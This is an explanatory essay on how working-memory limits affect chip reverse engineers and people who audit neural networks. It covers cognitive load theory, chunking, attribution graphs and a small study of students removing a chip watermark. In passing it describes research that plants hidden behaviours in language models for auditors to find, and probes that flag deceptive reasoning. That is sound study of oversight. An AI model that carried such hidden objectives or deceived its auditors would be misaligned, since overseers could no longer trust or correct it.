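# Working-memory limits in chip reverse engineering and in the human auditing of neural networks

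## The question and the terms it uses

Reverse engineering means finding out how an existing object works without its design documents. People reverse engineer computer chips to look for hidden additions to a design, to show that someone copied it, or to copy it themselves. Researchers now do something similar with trained neural networks, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers design the training process, but training produces the network's inner workings, so no design documents exist for them. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the same three steps for an engine, a piece of software and a neural network: break the object into simpler parts, form hypotheses about what the parts do and how they interact, and test those hypotheses. If a hypothesis fails its test, the analyst divides the object differently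 or thinks of a better hypothesis.

Software now does much of the dividing, but people still do much of the interpreting, and a person can keep only a few things in mind at once. Working memory is the mental system that holds those things for some seconds while the person reasons with them. *An Exploratory Study of Hardware Reverse Engineering Technical and Cognitive Processes* (Becker, Wiesen and colleagues, 2020), a small study of chip reverse engineers, suggested that working memory might affect how efficiently people do that job. The question is whether the same limit constrains people who inspect neural networks.

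The answer matters to anyone deciding which tools to build next. Neuronpedia, a public website for inspecting networks, can diagram a language model's computation on a user's text in a few seconds, but someone then has to read the diagram. If reading is the slow part, a tool that produces more diagrams, or more accurate ones, may barely improve the audit.

Related experiments have used AI systems as auditors. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted hidden behaviours in 56 language models and gave an AI agent various tools for finding them. Tools that produced accurate evidence when tested alone often failed to improve the agent's results. The agent used a good tool too rarely, could not separate useful evidence from noise, or drew the wrong conclusion from the evidence it had. The AI company Anthropic found something similar when it asked AI predictors whether a given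 edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Predictors with a tool for reading the model's internal activity did no better than one that saw only the transcript. Neither experiment measured human memory, but they show that a tool can be accurate without making an audit succeed.

Some human reading remains even when the analysis is automated. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes a line of research that replaces human analysis with automated pipelines. This research assumes that manual analysis is the bottleneck, which is a premise rather than a measurement of human analysts. The survey recommends that human experts review a random sample of the machine-written explanations, for example 5%, and it lists human oversight among the likely new bottlenecks.

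### The two stages of chip reverse engineering

*SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a review of 187 papers on chip reverse engineering, divides the work into recovering a netlist and analysing it. A netlist lists a chip's logic gates and memory elements and the connections between them. A gate is a tiny circuit that takes inputs of 0 or 1 and outputs a 0 or 1 by a fixed rule. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1; an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1; a NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. A memory element stores a 0 or 1 until the circuit updates it.

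The first stage is largely laboratory work. Technicians remove the chip's package, often with acid, strip the chip layer by layer, and photograph each layer in small tiles under an electron microscope. Software joins the tiles, identifies the wires and transistors, and works out which gates they form. Dust or an unevenly stripped layer can cause errors, some of which people still have to correct by hand.

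Suppose the result were a netlist of four gates, with the wires numbered w1 to w7:

| Gate | Type | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| g1 | NOT | w3 | w4 |
| g2 | AND | w1, w4 | w5 |
| g3 | AND | w2, w3 | w6 |
| g4 | OR | w5, w6 | w7 |

The second stage is to work out the circuit's purpose, which the table does not show even though it is complete. One way is to try values. If w3 is 0, then w4 is 1, so g2 passes w1 through unchanged, g3 outputs 0 whatever w2 is, and w7 equals w1. If w3 is 1, then w4 is 0, so g2 outputs 0, g3 passes w2 through, and w7 equals w2. The circuit is a switch, which engineers call a multiplexer, and w3 selects which of two inputs reaches the output. To reach this conclusion, a reader has to keep the result of the first case in mind while working through the second, or look back for it.

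Real netlists are far larger, and reverse engineers call them a "sea of gates". Becker and colleagues gave their participants netlists with no component names and no boundaries between modules. Karadağ and colleagues break the second stage into four steps: sort the gates into groups, identify what each group does, recover the algorithm the groups carry out together, and interpret that algorithm in the setting where the chip operates. Programs help most with the early steps. For example, a program may group memory elements that share a control signal because they probably store the bits of a single number. For the last step, the review found only manual analysis by experts. Experts would still have to interpret and check the intermediate results even if the programs were well integrated, partly because most of the programs assume a netlist without errors.

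Becker and colleagues distinguish manual inspection, in which the analyst reads the netlist as text or as a drawing, from scripts that the analyst writes to search it. In practice a reverse engineer moves back and forth between the two.

### What an auditor of a neural network sees

An auditor here is a person who inspects a trained neural network to find out what it computes or whether it has a hidden flaw. Anthropic describes alignment audits as investigations that look past a model's apparent behaviour for a hidden objective, and it has staged one with four teams of researchers. An auditor with full access to a network can read every number in it, without the acid and microscopes used to reverse engineer chips. But the network's obvious parts are poor units for analysis, because a single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

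Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in a network's internal activity that tend to respond to one recognisable thing. The activity at any moment is a long list of numbers, and a direction is a weighted mixture of them. A common way to find features is to train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activity as a combination of features. As Google PAIR explains, the training rewards the autoencoder for rebuilding the original activity accurately and for using few features at a time. A separate program then proposes a label for each feature.

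A feature dashboard is a page about one feature. It shows the texts that activate the feature, its effect on the model's outputs and often a suggested label. On Neuronpedia, users can also test the feature on new text. One Neuronpedia page has the label "documentation links and related topics". It lists words that the feature promotes, or makes more likely to come next, such as "Introduction", "Concepts" and "Installation", and words that it makes less likely, including "official" and, oddly, "documentation". The feature's density of 0.006% means that it is active on about one token (a word or piece of a word) in 17,000. The auditor has to decide whether the label is right. It may be, because the next word in the middle of a documentation link could well be a chapter title. Other pages are easier to interpret. On the page for one of 131,072 features in another model, all the promoted words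 are forms or fragments of "dashboard". On a third page, the label mentions managed dashboard projects, but the promoted words include "Resolved", "tidy" and the Korean word for clothes, all at nearly the same strength. The auditor must decide whether that label is wrong or the feature has no simple meaning.

An attribution graph is a diagram of the features active on one prompt and their estimated influence on each other and on the output. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave a model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and the model continued with "DAG". Their simplified graph has the prompt at the bottom and "DAG" at the top, with boxes for groups of features and arrows for the effect of one group on another. Three main paths run upward from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", each through features that promote that word's first letter in the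 right place, and they meet at features that promote "DAG". To produce a graph this simple, software first removed the less influential parts. With its default settings, this cuts the number of nodes tenfold and reduces the behaviour explained by a fifth. The remaining graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. The researchers then had to simplify it by hand, naming features and merging those that did the same job on this prompt, such as three that respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. They tried automatic grouping but found no method that could do all of it.

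Someone reading an attribution graph has to judge whether the original model uses the path the graph shows. The graph describes a stand-in model, in which more readable components replace some of the original ones, and the stand-in may reach the same answer by another route. To check, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for one of the words in the original model, and the features for its first letter weakened too, as expected from the graph. The method doesn't explain why the model moves information from one word to another, and they suspect this is why "National" has hardly any influence in the graph.

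A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one property from a network's internal activity. It is often a logistic regression, which turns the list of activity numbers *h* into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*))

The weights *w* and the constant *b* come from examples that people have already labelled. Suppose a probe for deceptive reasoning puts a score next to each reply in a transcript, and a reply about a spreadsheet scores 0.91, above the alarm threshold of 0.8. The auditor has almost nothing to read in the score itself, but has to judge whether the alarm is false. Barez and colleagues point out that this takes targeted interventions on the network, and that if the alarm is true, learning why the model deceives takes further analysis. The auditor may also face many alarms. If 10 replies in 1,000 are deceptive, and the probe flags 9 of those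 and 5% of the honest ones, the auditor gets about 59 alarms, of which about 50 are false.

### Working memory, chunks, cognitive load and external memory

Working-memory capacity is the number of items a person can hold and use at once. The usual estimate is three to five when the person cannot rehearse or group the items. A working-memory score is a person's result on a standard test, such as repeating a string of digits backwards, and is used to compare people.

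How much information one item can hold depends on what the person has learned. A chunk is several pieces of information that a person handles as one item because a learned pattern joins them. A beginner sees the netlist above as four gates and seven wires. An engineer who has seen many multiplexers may see one multiplexer, which leaves room in working memory for whatever it connects to. Three features inside a box on a screen become a chunk only when the auditor can think of them as a single thing.

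Cognitive load is the demand that a task places on working memory, through either the problem itself or its presentation. Printing the four gates on four separate pages doesn't make the circuit harder, but the reader has to remember wire numbers from page to page. Presentation can also burden users of tools for studying neural networks. In *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026), the main circuit graph was one of the displays that often overwhelmed users.

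External memory means notes, labels, diagrams or software that store information a person would otherwise have to remember. The label "multiplexer" written beside w7 is an example. A circuit-tracing program on the software repository PyPI also provides external memory by letting the user pin a node to keep it in view, write a note on it, or join several nodes into one. Such aids make it hard to infer anything from the capacity figure alone, because a limit of four items may matter little to someone who keeps good notes.

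### Two claims that are easy to run together

"Working memory limits the auditing of neural networks" can mean that any auditor slows down or makes mistakes once the task requires more items than a person can hold in mind. It can also mean that differences in working memory between people predict who does the work well. *Hardware Reverse Engineering* (2019), an overview of the chip field, lists the matching questions as separate research tasks. One is to analyse which parts of a netlist are simple and which are complex, and the other is to compare people's capacities to find predictors of success.

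Either claim can be true without the other. The table gives the minutes that auditors with low and high working-memory scores in two imaginary offices need for a small diagram and for a large one.

| Office | Auditor's score | Small diagram | Large diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | low | 10 | 40 |
| A | high | 10 | 40 |
| B | low | 30 | 30 |
| B | high | 15 | 15 |

In office A, the large diagram requires an auditor to relate twelve things at once. The low scorers can hold three and the high scorers five, so everyone has to keep rereading. This adds half an hour for each of them, and the score doesn't predict performance. In office B, the auditors follow one path a single arrow at a time, and the extra boxes in the large diagram lie off that path, so nobody has to remember more than two things. The high scorers still finish in half the time, perhaps because they learned the software faster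 during training. Their score predicts performance even though the task never fills anyone's working memory.

The manager of office A should pay for smaller diagrams or better note-taking software, and testing applicants' memory would not help. In office B, the memory test might help somewhat, and smaller diagrams might not help at all.

The claims also need different evidence. To test for the common limit, an experimenter varies the load and measures how the same people perform. To test for the differences, the experimenter measures many people's working memory and compares the scores with how well they audit, preferably after allowing for what they already know. A slowdown on larger diagrams does not prove the common limit by itself, since a larger diagram takes longer to read even for someone who forgets nothing. The evidence would be stronger if most of the slowdown disappeared once the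 auditors could take notes.

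## What theories of working memory predict for the two kinds of analysis

### How many items a person can hold

The best-known estimate of working-memory capacity is about seven items. The psychologist George Miller proposed it in 1956, in an article on "the magical number seven, plus or minus two", because people can usually repeat back a list of about seven digits or words. Cowan (2000), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, argued that Miller meant the number as a rough estimate and was more interested in how people remember more by grouping items into chunks. Cowan reviewed many kinds of experiment and put the average limit at about four chunks.

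The figures differ because people don't store an ordinary list item by item. Cowan's example is the string "fbicbsibmirs". Someone who recognises FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS can store the twelve letters as four chunks, but a researcher who counted letters would credit that person with a capacity of twelve. People with a second or two to spare can also group digits into twos and threes. If they rehearse the list by repeating it silently, the sound of the words may persist for a moment without taking up any of the limited store. To measure the store alone, experimenters have to prevent both grouping and rehearsal. They may have people repeat one word while the list appears, which stops rehearsal, or flash up more items than anyone has time to group. Under these conditions people remember about four items.

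One such test uses coloured squares. The experimenter flashes up *N* squares, blanks the screen, shows the squares again and asks whether a particular one has changed colour. Someone who remembers *k* of the squares knows the answer with probability *k*/*N*, and otherwise guesses "changed" with some probability *g*. So

P(spots a real change) = *k*/*N* + (1 − *k*/*N*) × *g*

P(correctly reports no change) = *k*/*N* + (1 − *k*/*N*) × (1 − *g*)

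These add up to 1 + *k*/*N* whatever *g* is, which gives

*k* = *N* × (P(spots a real change) + P(correctly reports no change) − 1)

A person who spots 85% of the changes among six squares, and correctly reports no change 80% of the time, can hold about 3.9 squares.

In *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024) ran this test with the squares in view for either 120 milliseconds or five seconds. The longer view gave a higher average, probably because people had time to group the squares. Psychologists still disagree about how many items working memory can hold, and some laboratories get six or seven with other tests. In one of these, people learn a key for each of nine visual features and then press the keys for all the features they see in a figure. Morra and colleagues found that this test gave an average one item higher than the 120-millisecond squares. They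 suggest that people in the squares test use one unit of capacity to keep in mind how to do the comparison. If they are right, an auditor who has to keep thinking about how an unfamiliar tool works has less capacity left for the network.

None of these figures applies directly to someone reading a diagram. Cowan excludes tests in which the display stays in view while people answer, because they can report what they remember, then look back and take in more. Cowan also excludes tests in which people must store intermediate results, because those results take up some of the space in working memory. Tasks that require constant updating remain hard even with three items. A reverse engineer with a netlist on the screen can look back, which helps, but also has intermediate results to store, so the practical limit could be higher or lower than four.

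Overload should also make people mix up which items belong together. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, had people remember lists of words and then tested them on one word chosen at random. They made more errors on longer lists, mostly by giving another word from the same list. They still knew which words they had seen, but not which belonged where. Someone tracing a netlist has to remember pairs such as "w4 is 0" and "w5 is 1", so the likely error is to swap the values.

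### How many variables a person can relate at once

Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005), in *How many variables can humans process?*, tested something closer to diagram reading. They gave 30 academics and graduate students, all used to reading such data, bar graphs of made-up results on everyday topics such as buying cakes. The participants had to complete a description of each graph by choosing the words that matched it. With two variables, the answer might be that people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and that the preference is stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate cake. With a third, that difference in strength may be greater for iced cakes than for plain ones. A fourth changes how much the icing matters. Participants have to consider all the variables together, because the effect of each depends on all the others.

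Each variable had two values, so *n* variables need 2ⁿ bars. The researchers compared one three-variable problem (8 bars) with a pair of two-variable problems (4 bars each), and one four-variable problem (16 bars) with a pair of three-variable problems. In each comparison, participants had about the same amount to read, but the number of variables they had to consider together changed. They were slower and less accurate with four variables than with three, and with five they did no better than chance. According to the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), a press release about the study, they also became less confident. One comment about the four-variable problems was "Everything fell apart and I had to go back".

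The participants had the graphs in front of them, so they are unlikely to have failed because they forgot the bars. They failed at relating the bars to each other. That makes the result more relevant to netlists than a test of memory for squares, although it is one experiment on one sort of problem. A five-variable problem also has 32 bars and a long, complicated description, which could make it too hard for other reasons. In the press release, Halford concluded that four dimensions "are the most that humans can conceive of". This goes too far, because the experiment deliberately stopped people from breaking the problem into parts, which most real problems allow.

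Halford's theory includes two ways to bring a problem below the limit. One is segmenting, which *What Do Transitive Inference and Class Inclusion Have in Common?* defines as working out intermediate results one after another. The other is chunking, which combines several variables into one but hides how they relate. *Planning Following Stroke* uses speed as an example. A driver who reads the speedometer has one number to think about instead of a distance and a time, but the needle doesn't show how the speed would change if the same journey took longer.

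People who cannot work around the working-memory limit may simplify the problem without meaning to. Halford warned that an overloaded worker may switch to a version of the task that leaves out some variables, and so make the wrong decision. For an auditor, this could be worse than giving up, because the result looks like a finished analysis.

### Cognitive load theory

The educational psychologist John Sweller developed cognitive load theory to explain why some material is hard to learn. The theory breaks a task into elements, which can be anything a person has to process, such as a symbol, a gate or a feature. According to Chen, Paas and Sweller (2023), in *A Cognitive Load Theory Approach to Defining and Measuring Task Complexity*, the load depends much more on how many elements a person has to consider together than on the total number. A student memorising the periodic table has more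 than a hundred symbols to learn, but can learn that Na is sodium without thinking about chlorine, so the load at any moment is low. Solving *a*/*b* = *c* for *a* involves only a few symbols, but each step makes sense only in relation to the others. Chen and colleagues count 28 interacting elements in this problem for a beginner, and one for an expert who already knows the whole solution.

The theory separates intrinsic load, which comes from the problem, from extraneous load, which comes from the presentation. In one example, Chen and colleagues count about eight elements when a geometry explanation is printed beside its diagram, and the learner has to search the diagram for each angle in the text. They count two when the steps are printed on the diagram itself, next to the angles they refer to. An auditor who reads a feature's label in one panel and looks for its node in another has to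 do the same kind of search.

An artifact's size therefore doesn't overload the reader by itself. Suppose a reader is working out the output of a circuit whose input values are on the page. If the gates form a chain, in which each gate takes the previous gate's output and one new input, the reader needs to remember only the latest result, so a chain of 100 gates takes no more memory than a chain of three. If the gates form a tree, in which each gate above the bottom level combines the outputs of two others, the reader has to remember the result of one branch while working through the other. Each extra level adds one result to remember, so a tree with *d* levels, which has 2ᵈ − 1 gates, requires the reader to hold *d* results at once. A five-level tree has only 31 gates but requires the reader to hold five results.

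Size still makes the analysis harder, because the reader of the long chain has to find the next gate 100 times without a slip. With 99% accuracy per step, the chance of getting all 100 steps right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

Ameisen and colleagues write that an attribution graph, even after software has pruned it to hundreds of nodes, contains "too much information to interpret all at once". If cognitive load theory is right, the difficulty depends on how many of those nodes a reader must interpret at once to answer a given question.

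### How experts get round the limit

Experts fit more into each item. The classic evidence comes from chess, where William Chase and Herbert Simon (1973), among others, tested how well players could remember positions. *Chunking in working memory via content-free labels* recounts that masters remembered positions from real games much better than novices did, but were no better with random positions. The masters' advantage therefore came from recognising common patterns and remembering each as one chunk, not from having a larger store. *An information theory analysis of spatial decisions in cognitive development* adds that their chunks include relations, such as one piece attacking or defending another, while novices are more likely to remember single pieces. An engineer who recognises a multiplexer likewise knows how its inputs relate to its output. The chess evidence doesn't show whether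 neural networks contain recurring patterns that auditors could recognise in this way.

*Chunking and Redintegration in Verbal Short-Term Memory* describes experiments in which people recalled less as the lists got longer, even when the number of chunks stayed the same. The mathematical model that fitted best allowed some chunks to break down into their components. The same might happen to an auditor who learned an hour ago to think of twelve features as one chunk.

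Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch (1995) proposed a further mechanism, long-term working memory. On their account, skilled people can quickly store new intermediate results in long-term memory and keep only the retrieval cues in working memory. Chen and colleagues cite this work for their claim that the limits on new information don't apply to information a person has already organised and stored. The two explanations of expertise make different predictions about interruptions. If an expert only has good chunks, a phone call should wipe out the current ones, whereas an expert with long-term working memory should be able to carry on where they left off.

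Anyone, expert or not, can write things down. *Toward a Theory of Programming Language and Reasoning Assistant Design* (Coblenz, 2021) lists note-taking, chunking and long-term memory as three ways programmers get round the limit. Looking up a note takes time, and a programmer who forgets to look may leave out an important fact. Chen and colleagues mention another drawback: people who are still exploring a problem can't tell which of the steps they have written down lead to the solution. *Theoretical basis for code presentation* (Speicher and Chandrasekar, 2025) reviews research on why such aids help. They seem to work mainly by freeing up working memory and, to a lesser extent, by reducing interference from old information. If so, notes should help most when working memory is nearly full.

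The accounts lead to different expectations for novices and experts:

| Account | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity limit alone | Struggles once more than about four new items matter together | Struggles at the same point if the material has no familiar patterns |
| Chunking | Handles gates or features one by one | Handles familiar groups as single items, but loses this advantage on random wiring |
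| Long-term working memory | Loses intermediate results when interrupted | Resumes after an interruption if the material is of a familiar kind |
| Cognitive load theory | Has many interacting elements to deal with and benefits from step-by-step guidance | Has few, and the same guidance may get in the way |
| External memory | Benefits from notes, but may not know what to write down | Needs notes less on familiar material and still needs them on new material |

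The guidance in the fourth row can hinder experts because, as Coblenz explains, they still have to process advice that doesn't help them.

### Counting the items in a circuit and in an attribution graph

Two small examples show how the theories apply to chips and to networks. In both, the reader can see the diagram, writes nothing down and starts without useful chunks. Each assumption, intermediate result and place to return to counts as one item.

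The circuit is the four-gate switch from the previous section: w4 = NOT w3, w5 = w1 AND w4, w6 = w2 AND w3, and w7 = w5 OR w6. The reader has worked out that w7 equals w1 if w3 is 0, and now traces backwards from w7 to find what it equals if w3 is 1.

| Step | What the reader does | Items held | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starts at w7 and sees that g4 makes it from w5 and w6 | first case; w3 = 1; return to g4 | 3 |
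| 2 | Goes back to w5, which g2 makes from w1 and w4 | first case; w3 = 1; return to g4; return to g2 | 4 |
| 3 | Goes back to w4 and finds that it is 0 | first case; w3 = 1; return to g4; return to g2; w4 = 0 | 5 |
| 4 | Returns to g2 and finds that w5 is 0 | first case; w3 = 1; return to g4; w5 = 0 | 4 |
| 5 | Goes back to w6 and finds that it equals w2 | first case; w3 = 1; return to g4; w5 = 0; w6 = w2 | 5 |
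| 6 | Returns to g4 and finds that w7 equals w2 | first case; w3 = 1; w7 = w2 | 3 |
| 7 | Combines the two cases | a switch that w3 controls | 1 |

So even four gates can require a reader to hold more than four items in mind, but the number is easy to reduce. Writing down the first case and the assumption that w3 is 1 keeps it to three at most. Working forwards from w3 keeps it to four at most, because there is no gate to return to.

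For the attribution graph, take the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which a language model completes with "Austin". Suppose the graph has eleven features: two that respond to "Dallas", three related to Texas, two that respond to "capital", two that promote the names of capital cities, and two that promote "Austin". These numbers are invented, and a real graph would have many more features. Both Dallas features feed all three Texas features, and both "capital" features feed both capital-naming features. The Texas and capital-naming features all feed both Austin features, which feed the output. That makes 22 arrows. Grouping the features by what they do leaves five boxes and five arrows.

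| Step | What the reader does | Items held, with groups | Count with separate features | Count with groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starts at the output and sees what feeds it | say Austin | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | Sees what feeds "say Austin" | say Austin; Texas; name a capital | 7 | 3 |
| 3 | Traces "Texas" back | say Austin; Texas; name a capital; Dallas | 9 | 4 |
| 4 | Sums up that branch and traces "name a capital" back | say Austin; Dallas leads to Texas; name a capital; capital | 9 | 4 |
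| 5 | Sums up the other branch | say Austin; Dallas leads to Texas; "capital" leads to naming a capital | 7 | 3 |
| 6 | Combines the branches | the model finds the state and names its capital | 2 | 1 |

In practice, someone reading the separate features would follow one path at a time, for example from one Dallas feature through one Texas feature to one Austin feature, and would need to remember only two or three items instead of nine. But there are 20 such paths, compared with two in the grouped graph, and no single path shows that the model combines Texas with the request for a capital. A reader who stopped after the Dallas paths would have a neat but half-complete explanation, which is the kind of simplification that Halford warned about.

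In one respect, attribution graphs require less memory than their size suggests. In Ameisen and colleagues' method, the input to a feature is the sum of its incoming arrows, and the feature becomes active if the sum passes a threshold. To find that sum, a reader can add up any number of arrows while remembering only the running total. However, the reader can't tell from the total how the inputs work together. If the Texas features contribute 3, the features for naming capitals contribute 4 and the threshold is 5, the total of 7 doesn't show that both groups are needed.

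Grouping also hides detail, as the speedometer does. If the third Texas feature received no input from the Dallas features and was active for some other reason, a single box labelled "Texas" wouldn't show it. An auditor looking for a hidden flaw might need that detail.

### The trouble with counting

Someone else might count the items in these examples differently. For instance, a reader who keeps a finger on g4 doesn't have to remember to return to it, which lowers the count by one in most rows of the circuit table.

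Cognitive load theory has the same difficulty. Chen and colleagues accept that nobody can measure precisely what a learner already knows, so their counts of interacting elements are estimates. Some of the counts look arbitrary. They count four elements in memorising the formula for the area of a parallelogram but one in memorising a much longer trigonometric formula, reasoning that a learner can memorise its symbols independently. It isn't clear why the same reasoning doesn't apply to the parallelogram formula.

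Measuring the different kinds of load separately is even harder. Kulsum, Solehuddin and colleagues (2025), in a letter about an article on the theory's use in clinical and medical education, call this one of the theory's most persistent challenges. Some critics argue that the theory is impossible to refute. Many versions of it include a third kind of load, germane load, which is the effort that goes into the learning itself. Speicher and Chandrasekar describe it as "good" load. A supporter of the theory can then attribute worse performance on a more demanding task to extraneous load and better performance to germane load.

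Chen and colleagues offer a partial reply. They count only intrinsic and extraneous load, so researchers can't use germane load to explain away a bad result. They also point out that most experiments compare tasks with very different counts, so an error of a few elements doesn't matter. And they argue that the alternatives are worse, since only two of the 24 definitions of task complexity they list account for what the person already knows.

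This defence is reasonable if researchers count the elements before they see the results. It doesn't help with small differences, such as whether a diagram requires four items or five. Chen and colleagues also concede that most work on counting concerns well-structured tasks such as mathematics. An audit is less structured, and the auditor often doesn't know at the start which elements matter.

### Predictions

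Even with rough counts, the theories make predictions that experiments or records of real work could refute.

- Parts that the reader can ignore should add search time and few errors. Parts that the reader has to consider together should cause a much steeper rise in both time and errors, starting somewhere around three to five new items. If performance depended only on the total number of parts, the theories would be wrong about this kind of work.
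- Notes should remove much of the cost of considering many parts together, and little of the cost of searching.
- Overloaded readers should tend to attach the right values to the wrong wires or features, or to leave a variable out of their explanation.
- Experts should do far better than novices on ordinary circuits and only slightly better on randomly wired gates. If their lead is just as large on random wiring, it comes from something other than chunks, such as better search habits.
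- Grouping features should help people answer questions about how the groups affect each other, and make it harder to answer questions about differences within a group. It should make little difference if a single path is enough to answer the question.

All of these concern the limit that everyone shares. The theories are less definite about differences between people, but they suggest that working-memory scores should predict performance best on tasks of moderate load, among people who have little experience and can't write things down. Easy tasks don't fill anyone's working memory, and very demanding ones, like the large diagram in office A, overload everyone.

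## Observations of chip reverse engineers at work

The idea that working memory matters in chip reverse engineering rests mainly on the study by Becker and colleagues. At most, their results can suggest whether people with higher working-memory scores work faster. They gave everyone the same task, so the study can't show whether more demanding circuits overload people.

### Eight students and a watermark

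Becker and colleagues would have preferred to study experts, but most work for government agencies or a few specialised companies and are unavailable to researchers, so the team trained students instead. Twenty-two cyber-security students volunteered for a course with six weeks of theory and eight weeks of practice on four increasingly difficult tasks. Five dropped out and three had incomplete data. From the remaining 14, the researchers chose eight who had averaged above 95% on the practice tasks.

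The students then had two weeks to remove a watermark from a netlist. A watermark is a signature that a designer hides in a circuit to prove later that someone copied it. The students played a thief who wants to copy the design without the signature. The netlist had 4,653 components: memory elements, multiplexers and look-up tables, which are small tables that give an output for each combination of up to six inputs. Fifty of the components were candidates for carrying the watermark, and 30 of them did. The students had the research paper that describes the watermarking scheme and a guide with example code, but had to work out for themselves how to find and remove the watermark.

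The reverse engineers used HAL, an open-source program that displays a netlist, lets the user click on components to inspect them, and runs the user's Python scripts. HAL recorded every click and every script run.

Becker and colleagues divided the task into three phases and used the recordings to find out when each student completed each phase. The percentages below are averages over the eight students.

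| Phase | What the analyst does | Complete when | Time | Script runs | Manual inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Candidate identification | Finds the components that might carry the watermark | A script has accessed all 50 candidates | 12% | 15% | 48% |
| 2. Candidate verification | Works out which of them carry it and reads the signatures | Scripts have extracted the data from all 30 targets | 58% | 55% | 42% |
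| 3. Realisation | Removes the watermark | A script has altered all 30 targets | 30% | 30% | 10% |

All the students went through the phases in this order, largely because a script has to access the 30 targets before it can alter them. The time spent on each phase is therefore more informative than the order. Finding the candidates was fairly quick because a script could search the netlist for their structure. Verifying them took more than half the time because the students had to write a program that extracted data from each candidate and tested what the candidate did.

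On average, each student ran 117 scripts and inspected 123 components by hand. The inspections mostly gave the students a starting point or a new idea, and they used scripts for the rest of the work. Habits varied a lot. In the first phase, one student inspected 217 components by hand and another inspected none.

Much of the work was trial and error with code. The researchers scored the progress made by each script for the fastest student, the slowest student and an expert who did the same task. For each person, between 71% and 81% of script runs made no progress, and the expert's share was only slightly lower than the students'.

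The scripts also served as external memory. At the end of the first phase, every student saved the candidates in a data structure and then had the computer go through them one by one, so nobody had to remember 50 components, or even five. Working memory may still have limited how well the students planned their scripts.

### The fastest and the slowest student

The fastest student, whom Becker and colleagues call P8, finished in 169 minutes. The slowest, P1, took 398.

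| | P8 | P1 |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 (minutes) | 20 | 54 |
| Phase 2 (minutes) | 111 | 228 |
| Phase 3 (minutes) | 37 | 116 |
| Script runs | 62 | 132 |
| Scripts without syntax errors | 47% | 73% |
| Components inspected by hand | 90 | 127 |
| Working-memory score | 126 | 108 |

The study's text reverses the Phase 2 times, giving 111 minutes for P1 and 228 for P8, but that must be a mistake. P1's three phases add up to the total of 398 minutes only if Phase 2 took 228. With 111 minutes for Phase 2, P8's phases add up to 168, one minute short of the total, presumably because of rounding.

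Both students began by clicking through the netlist and found relevant components within seven minutes. P8's first script contained the idea for finding the candidates and needed only small changes. P1 had a similar idea but wrote a more complicated program that searched more of the netlist than necessary. In the second phase, P8 split the problem into parts, solved one of them and adapted the same program to the others. While working out how to read the signatures, P8 was already thinking about how to remove them, which made the third phase short. P1 tried to extend the program from the first phase and ran three scripts without a clear direction.

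Both then got stuck on the same problem, reading the data out of the components. P8 solved it in 10 minutes and P1 in 72. P1 later spent another half hour inspecting components unrelated to the watermark, and in the third phase lost 47 minutes to handling binary strings.

Becker and colleagues suggest that P8's stronger working memory may have helped P8 divide the problem into parts more easily and recall more quickly what the course had taught about reading out data. The recordings are equally consistent with P8 having learned more from the course, which had covered all the methods needed for that step.

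Programming skill is another possible explanation. Becker and colleagues doubt it because P8 made more syntax errors, which are mistakes in the grammar of the code that stop a script from running. But programmers can often fix these in seconds. P1 lost time to overcomplicated program designs, and choosing a simple design is a large part of programming skill. Becker and colleagues didn't test programming skill separately, so they can't tell whether P8 was better at holding the problem in mind or at writing programs.

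### How far the students resemble experts

The expert had five years of experience, had used HAL before and rated their own skill four out of five. The expert took 162 minutes in total, barely faster than P8, and also divided the problem into parts and rarely got stuck for long. Becker and colleagues conclude that their students can stand in for experienced reverse engineers.

One expert is not enough to show this. The average student took 254 minutes, more than 50% longer than the expert. The close match with P8 could also mean that experience was of little help in this task, since everyone had an error-free netlist, a description of the watermark and a guide full of example code. Real chips often have hundreds of thousands or millions of components.

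The theories suggest that working-memory scores matter most among people with little experience, so a link among students might be weaker or absent among professionals. Becker and colleagues did not test the expert, to make this person harder to identify, but the expert's score would not have settled the question.

### Recalculating the working-memory result

Before the task, seven of the eight students took the parts of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a standard intelligence test, that measure working memory, processing speed (how quickly a person takes in visual information) and perceptual reasoning (how well a person interprets it). The eighth, P3, had the second-fastest time. Becker and colleagues considered the group too small for statistical analysis, but they plotted the scores against the solution times and noticed that students with higher working-memory scores tended to finish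 sooner, except for P6.

They also printed the numbers, so readers can calculate the correlation. A correlation of −1 would mean that solution time falls in a straight line as the score rises, and 0 would mean no straight-line trend. The average score was 113.9 and the average time was 264.7 minutes. The last column of the table gives each student's difference from the average score multiplied by their difference from the average time.

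| Student | Working-memory score | Minutes | Score minus average | Minutes minus average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 108 | 398 | −5.9 | 133.3 | −781 |
| P2 | 126 | 218 | 12.1 | −46.7 | −567 |
| P4 | 115 | 232 | 1.1 | −32.7 | −37 |
| P5 | 118 | 220 | 4.1 | −44.7 | −185 |
| P6 | 92 | 261 | −21.9 | −3.7 | 81 |
| P7 | 112 | 348 | −1.9 | 83.3 | −155 |
| P8 | 126 | 176 | 12.1 | −88.7 | −1,077 |

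The products add up to −2,721. The squared differences add up to 829 for the scores and 37,837 for the times, so the correlation is

*r* = −2,721 / √(829 × 37,837) = −0.49

Becker and colleagues' table of scores gives P8's time as 176 minutes, not the 169 in their text, but using 169 also gives −0.49.

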